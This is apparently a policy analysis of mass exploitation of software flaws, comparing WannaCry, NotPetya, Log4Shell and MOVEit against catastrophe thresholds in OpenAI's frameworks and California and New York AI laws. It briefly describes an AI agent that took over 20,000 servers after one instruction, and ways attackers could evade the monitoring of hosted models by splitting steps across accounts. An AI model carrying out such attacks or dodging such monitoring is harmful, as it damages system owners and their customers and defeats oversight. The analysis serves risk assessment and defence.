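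The board did not establish why. Technical difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason, since Log4Shell was easy to exploit, unlike PHP2Shell, for which attackers struggled to find a reliable method. The size of the response is a better explanation. Thousands of security staff worked through weekends and holidays. When they could not update a product, they blocked suspicious requests, removed the faulty part of the code or disconnected the server. CISA gave federal agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw, and another US agency threatened legal action against companies that left consumers' data exposed. Israel's cyber agency saw about three million attempts to exploit the flaw, and credited its quick recovery from the successful ones to having the right people and resources.

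There may also have been too few attackers to exploit so many potentially vulnerable devices at once, which would have limited the damage. The board did not test this idea. If it is right, a similar flaw could do much more damage once AI agents can handle the work that follows a break-in.

Defenders had to do a lot of work even where no attack succeeded. One US federal department spent 33,000 staff hours on Log4Shell, which is more than 16 years of full-time work. System owners who kept up with the fixes had to install four versions of Log4j in less than three weeks, because researchers kept finding further flaws. At the $50 an hour that Fang and colleagues assumed for a security expert, 33,000 hours would cost $1.65 million. If 1,000 organisations each had a tenth of that workload, they would have spent $165 million in total. Nobody seems to have calculated the actual total.

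The board also acknowledged that its evidence was incomplete. Many organisations kept no record of whether attackers had used Log4j against them, reporting of break-ins was mostly voluntary, and there was no central register of them. Counts of attempts were of little help because researchers were scanning the same servers as criminals. One security company judged that about 57% of the exploitation activity in the first week came from known malicious sources, while another attributed much of the earliest activity to security firms and researchers.

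In its 90-day review, the board heard from nearly 80 organisations and individuals, but acknowledged that it had missed some sectors, including medical devices and home networking equipment. Its conclusion covers only the first seven months, and the board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer.

These gaps matter more for espionage than for disruptive attacks. The board would have heard if ransomware had shut down hospitals across the United States, but it might not have heard if spies had quietly copied files in December and left themselves a way back in. However, US intelligence agencies said their own analysis did not contradict the board's account of the impact on American interests.

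### The theft of files from MOVEit

Companies and governments use MOVEit to send one another files, often containing personal data. The criminal group Cl0p began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit on 27 May 2023, according to CISA and FBI's *#StopRansomware* (2023). Its maker, Progress Software, warned customers on 30 May and released a fix the next day (Insurance Journal, 2023), so customers had no patch to install for the first four days.

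Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach* reports that data was already leaving hundreds of MOVEit installations in late May. Cl0p had used zero-days against similar programs before, including one in early 2023 that, by its own claim, gave it data from about 130 victims in ten days. *Reflections on the MOVEit data breach a year on*, a later account from the security company NCC Group, instead emphasises that Cl0p took advantage of organisations that were slow to patch in June and July. Slow patching may well have added victims.

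Cl0p, the group that attacked MOVEit, went from server to server without using a worm, stole files and threatened to publish them. It had often encrypted victims' files before, and Emsisoft thinks it had moved towards theft alone so that it could reach as many organisations as possible before a fix came out.

The count of victims rose for more than a year. By early August 2023, Emsisoft had found 597 organisations and 39.7 million people. By 28 June 2024, it had found 2,773 organisations and 95.8 million people, though it had probably counted some people more than once. A low count in the weeks after an attack, as with PHP2Shell, is therefore weak evidence that the attack did little damage.

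Most of these organisations were not running the vulnerable server themselves. Cybersecurity Dive calculated that 84% of the roughly 2,700 victims known at the start of 2024 had been exposed through a supplier. In some cases, the supplier had used a contractor whose subcontractor used MOVEit. An organisation could therefore have kept all its own machines up to date and still lost its customers' data.

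Emsisoft's $15.8 billion cost figure for MOVEit is an illustration. It multiplies IBM's average cost of $165 per breached record by the number of people affected. That average may be too high for a breach of this size, since an organisation that loses ten times as many records does not need ten times as many investigators or lawyers. At $10 per person, the same calculation would give about $960 million. The method also doesn't show when the costs arise. Criminals can use stolen personal data to commit fraud years later, and Cl0p did not keep its promise to delete the data it had taken from governments.

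About a fifth of the affected organisations worked in health, but neither Emsisoft nor the US agencies describe hospitals turning patients away. Cl0p probably limited the disruption by choosing not to encrypt files, which left the victims' systems running. Patching also limited the damage. A senior CISA official told Insurance Journal that many organisations had installed the fix before Cl0p could attack them.

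### Comparing the four episodes

| | WannaCry | NotPetya | Log4Shell | MOVEit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was a fix available when attacks began? | Yes, for 59 days | Yes for the Windows flaws, but it did not stop the tampered update or stolen logins | No, the official fix came a day after disclosure | No, the fix came four days later |
| How did it spread? | A worm, over the internet and internal networks | A software update, then a worm within and between organisations | Attackers scanned for vulnerable servers | Attackers stole files from one server after another |
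| Known victims | Over 200,000 computers | Over 300 organisations | Unknown | 2,773 organisations, up to 95.8 million people |
| Cost | Not calculated for the NHS in 2017 | Over $900 million for three victims, perhaps $10 billion in total | 33,000 staff hours at one department, total unknown | Not measured, $15.8 billion as an illustration |
| Effect on essential services | About 19,494 cancelled appointments, five hospitals diverting patients | Hospital systems down for about a week | No significant attacks known by July 2022 | Data theft, with no reported loss of hospital care |
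| What limited the damage? | A kill-switch and the weekend | Little or no spread over the open internet | A very large response, possibly attacker scarcity | Quick patching by some owners, no encryption |

The cost figures are not a sound basis for ranking the episodes because they measure different things. The $900 million for NotPetya is what three victims spent, the $15.8 billion for MOVEit is an estimate calculated by multiplication, and the figure for Log4Shell covers one department's staff time. MOVEit may have cost more than NotPetya or much less.

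The cases are also a poor sample because they are famous for the damage they did or that experts feared they would do. They cannot show how much damage a typical campaign does or how often one becomes a disaster. There must be many campaigns like WP-SHELLSTORM that no government has investigated. A fair estimate would need a sample of campaigns chosen without knowing their outcomes. All four episodes also came before the first published tests of AI agents on known flaws.

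Given those limits, shared software looks necessary for losses on this scale but far from sufficient. Every case involved shared software, including the one with the least recorded damage. The attack through M.E.Doc has by far larger documented losses than Log4j, even though M.E.Doc was used mainly by firms that did business in Ukraine and Log4j was in products all over the world.

The two worms caused the most visible disruption. Both stopped organisations from working within hours, leaving little time to respond. But Cl0p reached hundreds of servers without a worm, so an attack does not have to spread by itself to hit many victims. Self-spreading may matter more for how far an attack gets inside each organisation, since NotPetya could move from one computer to most of a company's network.

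It is harder to judge how much destructive intent added to the damage. NotPetya was the only one of the four meant mainly to destroy, but it was also the only one that spread with stolen logins, and either could explain its high cost. A hospital that refused to pay WannaCry's ransom still had to restore its systems, so the attackers' intent made little difference to it. Intent has more influence on which attacks happen. An attacker who only wants to cause damage does not need to profit from a break-in, so cheaper break-ins would help them more directly than they would help criminals seeking money.

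Losses were larger in at least three of the four episodes because organisations depended on one another. More English trusts were disrupted without a recorded infection than with one. NotPetya reached Heritage Valley through another organisation's network, and most of MOVEit's victims lost data that a supplier was holding. The number of machines an attacker breaks into can therefore seriously understate the number of organisations harmed. It can also overstate the harm, because a hidden backdoor on a bakery's website may never affect anyone else.

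## Do many small breaches add up to a catastrophe?

Small breaches can add up to a catastrophe as California and New York define it, but only if the loss comes from a single incident. Neither state's AI law explains when thousands of breaches count as one incident. Both laws set the threshold at $1 billion, which the combined loss would exceed if 20,000 businesses each lost a little over $50,000. OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins at hundreds of billions of dollars, more than any known episode of mass exploitation has cost.

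### The severity lines in use

| | Harm to people | Financial harm | Single incident required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes |
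| New York, RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes |
| EU, Code of Practice | No number | No number | No |

If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's two financial thresholds differ by a factor of 200. OpenAI set the higher one at that level so that the largest risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it notes that its safeguards also address many smaller harms. The Governance Framework uses the lower threshold because OpenAI wrote that document to comply with the law.

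OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also sets out five tests for deciding whether to track an area of capability, such as cybersecurity. One is whether the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel it immediately or that there would be no feasible way to remedy it. This test is separate from the definition of severe harm. A sudden attack could pass it even if every victim eventually recovered. A year of small thefts would be less likely to pass, because the losses would build up slowly and people would have time to respond.

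The $1 billion threshold comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on this scale. OpenAI's version mentions deaths but not serious injuries. This may not matter, since OpenAI gives the numbers as examples of what its definition includes. If it does, the effect would be greatest for attacks on hospitals, which are probably more likely to injure 51 people than to kill 51.

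California's law covers cyberattacks only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The attack by the agent that took over 20,000 servers might qualify, because the agent worked alone for a week after receiving one instruction. The break-ins at 600 FortiGate firewalls probably would not, however large the losses, because a person directed the AI tools throughout. The law also excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form. That could exempt a model that only repeats a published exploit, but it would hardly exempt one that runs the exploit against thousands of servers.

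The law also excludes falls in the value of shares. It defines property as tangible or intangible, so stolen money presumably counts. It is less clear whether the law covers the sales a shop loses while its website is down, or the overtime it pays staff to restore the site. The Preparedness Framework's phrase, "economic damage", would more naturally include both.

The California Assembly described an earlier version of California's bill that set the threshold at 100 people, and the original bill in the New York State Senate used the same number. Both states later halved the number of people but kept the $1 billion threshold, which suggests that neither number marks a natural boundary. The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also includes California's human oversight condition and exclusion of share values. It takes effect on 1 January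 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Both laws require large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. Neither law automatically bars the release of a model that could cause harm above these lines, so the definition mainly affects which dangers a company has to assess. If such harm happens, the developer has to report it within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

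By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, as quoted in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines a systemic risk partly by its significant impact on the EU market and its ability to spread "at scale across the value chain". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of this voluntary code that covers the most advanced models, adds features that make a risk more likely to be systemic, including speed, chain reactions, damage that is hard to reverse, and a few actors causing disproportionate harm.

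The code's cyber category covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", and it lists "attack scaling" as one way a model could increase their impact. Mass exploitation is clearly large-scale, but whether it is sophisticated enough is as doubtful here as under Anthropic's threshold.

### How many victims would it take?

The next table shows how many victims it would take to reach $1 billion and $200 billion.

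| Average loss per victim | Victims needed for $1 billion | Victims needed for $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 2 million | 400 million |
| $5,000 | 200,000 | 40 million |
| $50,000 | 20,000 | 4 million |
| $5 million | 200 | 40,000 |

The average loss matters as much as the number of victims, but people usually know less about it. A firm that loses all its files and has no backup could easily lose $50,000, while one with an unnoticed backdoor may lose nothing. Losses from the WP-SHELLSTORM campaign would have to average $40,000 per site across its 25,000 sites to reach $1 billion. That seems implausible unless the people who bought the access used it for something like ransomware.

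Losses at small firms alone would be unlikely to reach $200 billion. Shadowserver found about 511,000 web servers running outdated versions of Microsoft's IIS. If each belonged to a different owner who lost $50,000, the total would be about $25.6 billion. A larger loss would require a flaw in more common software, or some very large companies among the victims. FedEx lost $400 million to NotPetya, as much as 8,000 firms losing $50,000 each.

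NotPetya almost certainly caused more than $1 billion in losses, since three victims alone lost over $900 million. MOVEit's losses could be above or below that amount, and nobody has a reliable total for WannaCry or Log4Shell. Mass exploitation has therefore probably caused losses as large as the state laws specify, but a future campaign would have to cost about 20 times the $10 billion estimate for NotPetya to reach OpenAI's threshold.

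The threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries may be easier to cross than the $1 billion threshold. At least 139 patients in England lost an urgent cancer referral because of WannaCry. More than a third of them would have had to die or suffer serious injury to cross the threshold, and no NHS organisation reported any harm to patients. But a campaign that hit 20,000 organisations, including 200 hospitals, would cross it if slightly more than one patient for every four hospitals died or was seriously injured, even if the campaign cost well below $1 billion.

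### When are many breaches one incident?

California and New York both use the phrase "single incident" without defining it. Several breaches could count as one incident because they share a flaw, an attacker, an AI model or a period of time. These tests often give different results, as four invented cases show.

| Case | Same flaw? | Same attacker? | Same model? | Same week? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
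| One attacker uses a model to exploit one flaw at 20,000 firms in a week | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 500 unrelated criminals use the same model to rob 40 firms each over a year | No | No | Yes | No |
| 500 unrelated criminals use the same new exploit in the week it becomes public | Yes | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| An AI worm finds a different weakness in each machine | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly |

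An attacker who hits 20,000 firms in a week has caused one incident under almost any interpretation. People already call NotPetya one attack, although it had more than 300 victims.

The criminals who share a model also rob 20,000 firms (500 × 40). At $50,000 per firm, the total is again $1 billion, but each criminal is responsible for only $2 million. Most people would call this 500 crime sprees rather than one incident. The wording of the laws supports this, because an incident "involving a frontier model" includes the model but isn't defined by it. If the criminals supervised the model's work, the condition about human oversight would exclude the attacks anyway.

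Yet the developer may have made the same mistake in both cases by releasing a model without adequate safeguards. If none of the robberies could have happened without the model, better safeguards would have prevented $1 billion in losses either way. Total expected harm therefore seems more relevant than the number of incidents for deciding how to protect a model. A single-incident rule makes more sense for reporting, because a company needs to know which event to report.

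If all harm is added up, a model that helped spammers cost a billion people one dollar each would also cause $1 billion in harm, though few people would call that a catastrophe. A widely used model will also play some part in a lot of ordinary crime. Any rule that adds up harm across users would therefore need at least to count only marginal uplift, and probably only over a fixed period.

The other tests don't work much better alone. Grouping breaches by flaw would put the botnet operators who tried to exploit PHP2Shell in the same incident as unrelated suspected state hackers. It would also make Log4Shell a single incident that might last a decade, while splitting the AI worm's attack into a separate incident for each weakness. Grouping by attacker requires knowing who the attacker was, and it is ambiguous when one group breaks in and sells the access to others. A one-week limit would split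 up the FortiGate campaign, which lasted more than five weeks, and an attacker could stay below the threshold by working slowly.

The European Commission's chapter defines risk without a single-incident condition, which avoids the problem. It tells companies to consider how many people use a model, and the number, capacity and motivation of those who might misuse it, which would include the 500 criminals. Companies may cover several similar serious incidents in one report if they happen close together, but this doesn't combine the harm. The Preparedness Framework has no single-incident condition either. At $2 million per criminal, though, it would take 100,000 criminals to reach $200 billion.

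### Why a shared flaw makes the worst year worse

The expected number of breaches can be the same whether firms are breached separately or together, but the worst outcomes are very different. Suppose each of 10,000 firms has a 2% chance of a breach every year. If the breaches are independent, the average is 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 a year. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the number varies, is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14. Most years would have between about 170 and 230 breaches, and a year with more than 250 would come once in several thousand years.

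Now suppose all 10,000 firms use the same program, and each year attackers have a 2% chance of finding a flaw in it and breaching every firm. The average is still 200 breaches a year, but 98% of years have none and the other 2% have 10,000. The standard deviation is 1,400, which is 100 times larger than if the breaches were independent.

This difference matters a great deal to insurers, who use the term "accumulation" for the danger that policies that look separate depend on the same thing. If each breach costs $50,000, the average bill is $10 million a year in both cases. With independent breaches, an insurer that could pay $12.5 million a year would almost always have enough. With the shared flaw, it would need $500 million in the bad year. An insurer that saved $10 million a year would have $100 million after a decade without a bad year, only a fifth of what it would need.

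Ten years without the shared failure would also be poor evidence that the risk was low, because with a 2% chance each year, the chance of avoiding it for a decade is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. So if no episode of mass exploitation has yet cost $200 billion, that does not rule out a small yearly chance of one that does.

Real software flaws, including PHP2Shell and Log4Shell, have been less extreme than this example because no attack worked on every machine before its owner could respond. The arithmetic explains why a shared flaw can be so dangerous, but it doesn't estimate how often one will lead to disaster.

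Some of this danger may have gone unnoticed because there have been too few attackers to exploit every unpatched system. If the 10,000 firms take a month to install a fix, a small crew can breach only a few of them in that time, but an AI agent that can take over 20,000 servers in a week could breach them all.

If the model shared by the 500 criminals raised each firm's yearly risk from 2% to 6%, there would be about 600 breaches in a typical year instead of 200. Annual losses would triple from $10 million to $30 million, but they would be spread across the year and fairly predictable. The shared flaw, by contrast, creates a small chance of a terrible year. A severity threshold for single incidents is much better at catching that terrible year than a steady increase in breaches.

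### Are recoverable losses different in kind?

One objection to adding up small breaches is that the total doesn't show what kind of harm people suffer. A firm can restore its files, claim on its insurance or borrow money, but deaths can't be reversed. If 20,000 bakeries, dentists and garages lose $50,000 each, some will close, but customers can usually go elsewhere. Losing electricity or hospital care for weeks would be worse even if the financial cost were the same, because people depend on those services to stay alive.

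The frameworks give this objection some support. Under OpenAI's test for tracking a capability, the harm must be either impossible to remedy or immediate. Under the European Commission's chapter, irreversibility makes a risk more likely to count as systemic but is not required. Companies that sign the code have two days to report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to property. But they have 10 days to report a death, so the deadlines do not rank harms by severity.

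The main reply is that losses are recoverable only if someone is available to help. Suppose there are 1,000 specialists, and each of the 20,000 firms has to close until one of them has spent a week repairing its systems. A firm loses $5,000 for every week it is closed. If the breaches are spread evenly over a year, about 385 firms need help each week, so none has to wait, and each loses $5,000, for a total of $100 million.

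If all 20,000 breaches happen at once, the specialists need 20 weeks to reach everyone. The average firm is closed for 10.5 weeks and loses $52,500, for a total of $1.05 billion. That is more than ten times what the same breaches would cost if the firms didn't have to queue for repairs. Some firms might also run out of money while they wait, and their owners could not then recover the loss.

There is little evidence on how close real campaigns have come to this. The people who dealt with Log4Shell were mostly preventing break-ins rather than rebuilding destroyed systems, and the kill switch stopped WannaCry before it could test the limits of repair in England. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists "underfunded maintenance and recovery" among decades-old cybersecurity problems. This fits the worry that there is little spare capacity for repair, but the paper does not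 measure that capacity.

A shared flaw can also make repairs easier, because every owner can use the same fix. WordPress was able to force its fix onto affected sites automatically. AI agents might do much of the specialists' work. In the example, doubling the number of repairs per week would cut the average closure from 10.5 weeks to 5.5 and the total loss to $550 million. But a fix only prevents new break-ins through the flaw. It does not decrypt files or remove a backdoor that an attacker has already installed, and this recovery work may differ from one firm to the next.

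The objection is also weaker when some of the victims are not ordinary shops. An attacker who picks targets because they are vulnerable may hit a hospital, a pharmacy supplier or a water company without meaning to, and NotPetya disrupted care at Heritage Valley. If one hospital closes, patients can go to another, but not if the nearby hospitals use the same software and fail on the same day.

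## Should only breaches of hardened systems count?

The best reason to count only breaches of hardened systems is that a looser threshold could hold back defenders as well as attackers. The weakest reason is that any model able to breach a hardened system can also breach soft ones, which leaves out models that can breach only soft ones. No AI developer seems to have published a full argument for a hardened-only threshold. This section therefore reconstructs one in six premises, based on the wording of the frameworks and one outside commentary, and the companies might not accept all of them.

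### Do existing tools already do the job?

Criminals were breaking into poorly secured systems long before language models existed, so a model that helps them may add little. The Frontier Model Forum says that almost all current thresholds already focus on what a model adds. The disagreement is about what to compare the model with.

Under OpenAI's "net new" test, an old kind of attack can count as new if existing tools, such as those of 2021, did not allow it at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker. The claim that attacks on soft targets are nothing new therefore holds only if we ignore who is attacking and the cost.

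The size of the uplift also depends on the attacker. Suppose a skilled crew can breach 15,000 servers without a model and 20,000 with it, while a novice can breach 100 without it and 2,000 with it. The model adds 5,000 breaches for the crew and 1,900 for each novice. With one crew and 100 novices, all attacking different servers, the novices account for 190,000 of the 195,000 extra breaches. A test that measured uplift only for the skilled crew would miss nearly all of them.

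OpenAI uses the term "marginal risk" for a different comparison. If another company releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm, because attackers can use the other model. OpenAI may then lower its safeguards, but only if it rigorously confirms that such a release has happened and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other company.

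This provision matters a great deal for n-days, because open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 can already exploit some of them. A developer could argue that refusing to adapt an old exploit achieves little when anyone can download a model that will do it. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, a large total increase can go unnoticed. Suppose a novice can breach 100 servers with the tools of 2021, and five successive models from different companies each raise that number by 400. The novice can then breach 2,100 servers, though each developer would have measured an increase of only 400.

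A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI uses one in its High threshold for biology, which compares a novice using the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Its High threshold for cybersecurity has no such baseline.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk more broadly, to include threats that AI amplifies as well as those it introduces. Under that definition, mass exploitation counts if AI makes it much cheaper or more common. The paper's survey still partly supports the view that models add little. Most of the AI-driven attacks on software in the survey were research demonstrations, whereas phishing, deepfakes and other attacks on people were already happening on a large scale.

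The FortiGate campaign has since made that view harder to defend, at least for attacks that require different work for each victim.

### Is patching enough of a remedy?

Another reason to exclude soft targets is that their owners can usually protect themselves by installing patches. Developers should therefore focus their safeguards on attacks that nobody else can prevent.

One test in OpenAI's framework is whether people could remedy a harm. The test concerns harm that has already happened, whereas a patch can only prevent harm. Installing a patch after a criminal has stolen files does not recover them. The test therefore does not support counting only breaches of hardened systems, though it may seem to at first.

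The main problem is that many owners are slow to install fixes, as UK figures cited by Murphy and Stone suggest, and others have no fix to install.

A threshold is supposed to reflect how much harm a model could help cause, whoever deserves the blame. One could argue that breaches of unpatched systems are the owners' fault, and that a developer should not have to restrict its model because a company neglected its servers. That seems fair when the company bears the loss, but less fair when the loss falls on a hospital's patients or a credit agency's customers, who had no say in when anyone installed updates.

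A better reply is that patching protects a server against every attacker, while one model's safeguards affect only its users. OpenAI argues that defenders have a temporary advantage, "a defender's window", and should use it to fix weaknesses before strong offensive models become widely available. It wants governments to give defenders advanced AI and to require AI companies and their users to secure the systems they control.

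A given model would be less dangerous if more owners patched their servers. Suppose an agent succeeds against half of the unpatched servers it attacks. If 30% of a million servers are unpatched, it can take control of 150,000. If owners reduce the unpatched share to 3%, it can take control of only 15,000. A developer could then reasonably relax its safeguards against such attacks.

But a new model can appear overnight, while owners may take years to improve their patching. Murphy and Stone also warn that neglected firms will need to do more than catch up with today's best defenders, because attackers will be able to produce exploits sooner. Better patching should reduce the danger, but that doesn't justify ignoring it in the meantime.

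### Are the most important systems hardened?

OpenAI justifies its Critical threshold partly by the danger that one person or group could hack military or industrial systems. If all such systems are hardened, a model that can breach only unhardened systems cannot hack them. OpenAI does not state that they are all hardened, but a threshold that counts only breaches of hardened systems depends on something like that assumption.

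The 2017 Equifax breach shows why it is risky to assume that a wealthy company holding extremely sensitive data has secured all its servers. One overlooked application was enough to expose records on about 148 million people.

Large organisations are especially likely to leave some applications unpatched. Suppose a company has 1,000 applications and a 99.9% chance of patching each one on time, which is more reliable than most companies are. If the misses are independent, the chance that it overlooks at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A person looking for the missed application might give up, but an AI agent could check all 1,000.

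Even specialists can be wrong about whether a system is hardened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. Experts later determined that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra then needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public release.

Murphy and Stone give other examples of important organisations with serious weaknesses. Attackers linked to the Chinese government breached Microsoft in 2023, and a US government review partly blamed the company's "inadequate" security culture. Poor management and internal politics contributed to a highly damaging breach of the US government's personnel office. They also cite Andrew Lohn's observation that small organisations that can't afford adequate cyber defence often include providers of critical infrastructure.

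These cases do not show that old flaws are enough to cause a catastrophe. The attackers at Equifax stole data but did not shut down hospitals or power stations. If the breach had cost $10 for each person affected, the total would have been about $1.5 billion. That would exceed the $1 billion threshold in the California and New York laws but fall far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. An attacker who reaches an office computer at a water company may also be unable to control its pumps, which may be on a separate network.

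A supporter of the hardened anchor could therefore make the narrower claim that the systems people depend on to stay alive usually have at least one layer of protection that attackers cannot get through using old flaws. That may be true of many power stations, but too many English hospitals lacked such a layer in 2017, when WannaCry forced five of them to send emergency patients elsewhere.

The Frontier Model Forum's two examples of catastrophic attacks, NotPetya and the Morris worm, do not fit a hardened-only threshold well either, because both did their damage by reaching many machines. The Morris worm spread across the early internet in 1988, partly by guessing weak passwords. NotPetya does not clearly support counting breaches of unpatched systems, though, because it could also take over fully updated computers.

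OpenAI's planning for Astra includes a similar danger. Its catastrophic scenarios are the disruption of critical infrastructure, an intrusion into international finance with multibillion-dollar consequences, and a "wormable" exploit (one that a worm could use to spread) against a widely deployed system. The worm's damage would depend largely on how many machines share the flaw, which a test against one hardened machine cannot measure.

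### Would a soft-target threshold trip too early?

If exploiting most known flaws from their descriptions were enough to cross the threshold, GPT-4 would have crossed it in 2024, when it exploited 13 of the 15 flaws that Fang and colleagues tested. No catastrophe followed, so a threshold that treats such a model as catastrophic seems to raise a false alarm.

This is a good argument against that particular threshold. GPT-4 did not have to find thousands of victims, adapt an exploit to each of them or turn the access into money. A threshold that required those steps would have excluded it.

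The lack of a catastrophe is only modest evidence that such models are safe. If GPT-4's abilities had created a 5% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of seeing none in two and a half years would have been 0.95²·⁵, or about 88%. With a 50% chance each year, it would have been about 18%. The record is therefore much stronger evidence against very high estimates of the danger than against moderate ones.

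A threshold that nearly every model crosses would also do little to help a developer identify the more dangerous models. OpenAI has already retired two tests it used for its High cyber rating, including CVE-Bench, because its models had become too good at them.

A more serious concern is that safeguards against n-day exploits could hinder routine security work at many organisations. A security team may need a working exploit to check whether an old flaw affects its own servers, or whether a fix has worked. Far fewer defenders need to develop zero-day exploits against browsers.

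When OpenAI released Astra, it warned that the model's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It expected them to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. In one set of tests based on defensive uses, the safeguards blocked 92% of exploit development and red-teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). OpenAI reserves some of this work for approved users.

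Giving trusted defenders wider access reduces the problem. OpenAI allows eligible members of its Daybreak Blue programme to use GPT-6 Sol and the weaker GPT-6 Luna with fewer refusals for authorised defensive work. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a specialised model that finds exploitable flaws and develops fixes, and said it was expanding access for trusted defenders (*GPT‑6 Cyber*). Guo and colleagues also recommend giving defenders early access.

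Such programmes may work best for organisations that already have good security teams. A dentist with a neglected server is unlikely to apply, but the firm that maintains the server might. If approval is slow or difficult, a soft-target threshold could leave some of the most vulnerable organisations with less help.

How much it matters if a model crosses a threshold too early depends on what happens next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* rates all three GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI still released them with safeguards. A Critical rating is more disruptive. When OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, it paused work that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI also estimated in August that monitoring its models added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. The concern about crossing a threshold too early is therefore a much stronger argument against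 treating breaches of poorly defended systems as catastrophic than against giving them a lower tier.

### Will small-scale misuse come first?

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse. This applies only to models that people use through a company's servers, since the company can withdraw them. The commentary does not defend a hardened-only threshold, and it raises the concern that OpenAI's cyber thresholds may be inadequate. Still, if its prediction is right, developers have less need to prepare for mass exploitation in advance.

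OpenAI relies on a similar idea when it judges safeguards. One way to demonstrate that a model is safe enough is to show that monitoring can stop malicious users before they cause an "unacceptable scale of harm". This suits mass exploitation quite well, because the damage builds up one victim at a time. If an agent breaches servers at a steady rate of 20,000 a week and its provider shuts it down after a day, it will have breached about 2,860, or one seventh of the week's total.

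A faster response would help much more. When monitoring its own research, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the work. If OpenAI could monitor customers as closely, it might stop the agent after about 120 servers.

An attacker may need the model only to write the exploit. An ordinary program can then run the exploit, so closing the attacker's account will not stop the attack. A worm leaves even less time to respond, because it may reach thousands of machines before anyone links the attack to an AI model.

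Misuse can also stay hidden longer than the prediction assumes. OpenAI warns that users can combine steps that each look harmless and spread them across several accounts or products. The FortiGate campaign went on for weeks even though it relied on commercial AI services. Victims may not notice either, and a small business might never find a hidden backdoor.

After a developer releases an open-weight model, no one can turn off the copies that criminals have downloaded. People might still notice the first attacks and warn system owners to install fixes, but the last good opportunity to prevent misuse is when the developer decides whether to publish the weights.

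Early misuse is useful as a warning only if somebody acts on it, so developers would have to decide in advance how many small attacks are too many and how they would respond. The prediction is a reason to monitor hosted models closely, but developers would still need some threshold below the one for hardened systems.

### Does the harder test cover the easier one?

A threshold for hardened systems will catch a model that can breach them, and such a model should also be able to breach soft ones. Adding soft targets to the threshold therefore seems unnecessary.

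The first step is mostly true, although a model that can breach one hardened system may cost too much to run against thousands of soft ones. The conclusion doesn't follow, because some models can breach soft systems but not hardened ones, and a threshold that counts only breaches of hardened systems would miss them.

OpenAI's GPT-6 models show how large that gap can be. The table gives the results that OpenAI reported in September 2026.

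| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber rating | High | High | Critical |
| ExploitBench, older known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 43.4% | 81.7% | 100% |
| V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 | 0% | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| Sandbox Bench, 22 targets, nearly all with zero-days | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The ExploitBench scores include partial credit, so Sol may have fully exploited fewer than 81.7% of the flaws. On ExploitGym, which counts only complete exploits, Sol succeeded on 22.1% of 869 known flaws (about 192) and Luna on 11.6% (about 101). Both models did far worse than Astra on the zero-day targets. A threshold that counts only breaches of hardened systems would therefore exclude both models, even though they can exploit a substantial number of known flaws.

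Memorisation may have inflated the scores on older flaws. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled and used a different one, from 2024. Memorisation makes the benchmark a worse measure of skill. But memorised exploits are still part of the danger for a soft-target threshold, because an attacker can use an exploit against an unpatched server whether the model remembered it or worked it out.

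Attackers may still prefer the stronger model if they can get it. The testing company Irregular estimated that Astra cost about a third as much as GPT-5.6 Sol per successful solution, assuming the same price per token (the units of text companies charge for). A more capable model can cost less to use because it needs fewer tokens to succeed. But Astra has stronger safeguards, which may push criminals towards weaker models.

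The best models can progress quickly from the lower bar to the higher one. OpenAI published its High rating for GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and rated the newer GPT-6.2 Sol Critical eight weeks later. A separate soft-target threshold can still matter after the best models have crossed both bars, because companies will keep releasing smaller and cheaper models, some with published weights, and each new one may cross only the lower bar.

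The location of the higher bar is also somewhat unclear. OpenAI's own experts saw Astra break into hardened software, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and used zero-days against browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. The two sets of tests used different targets, so their results do not contradict each other, but they show that a developer who waited for success against every kind of hardened system could wait much longer than OpenAI did.

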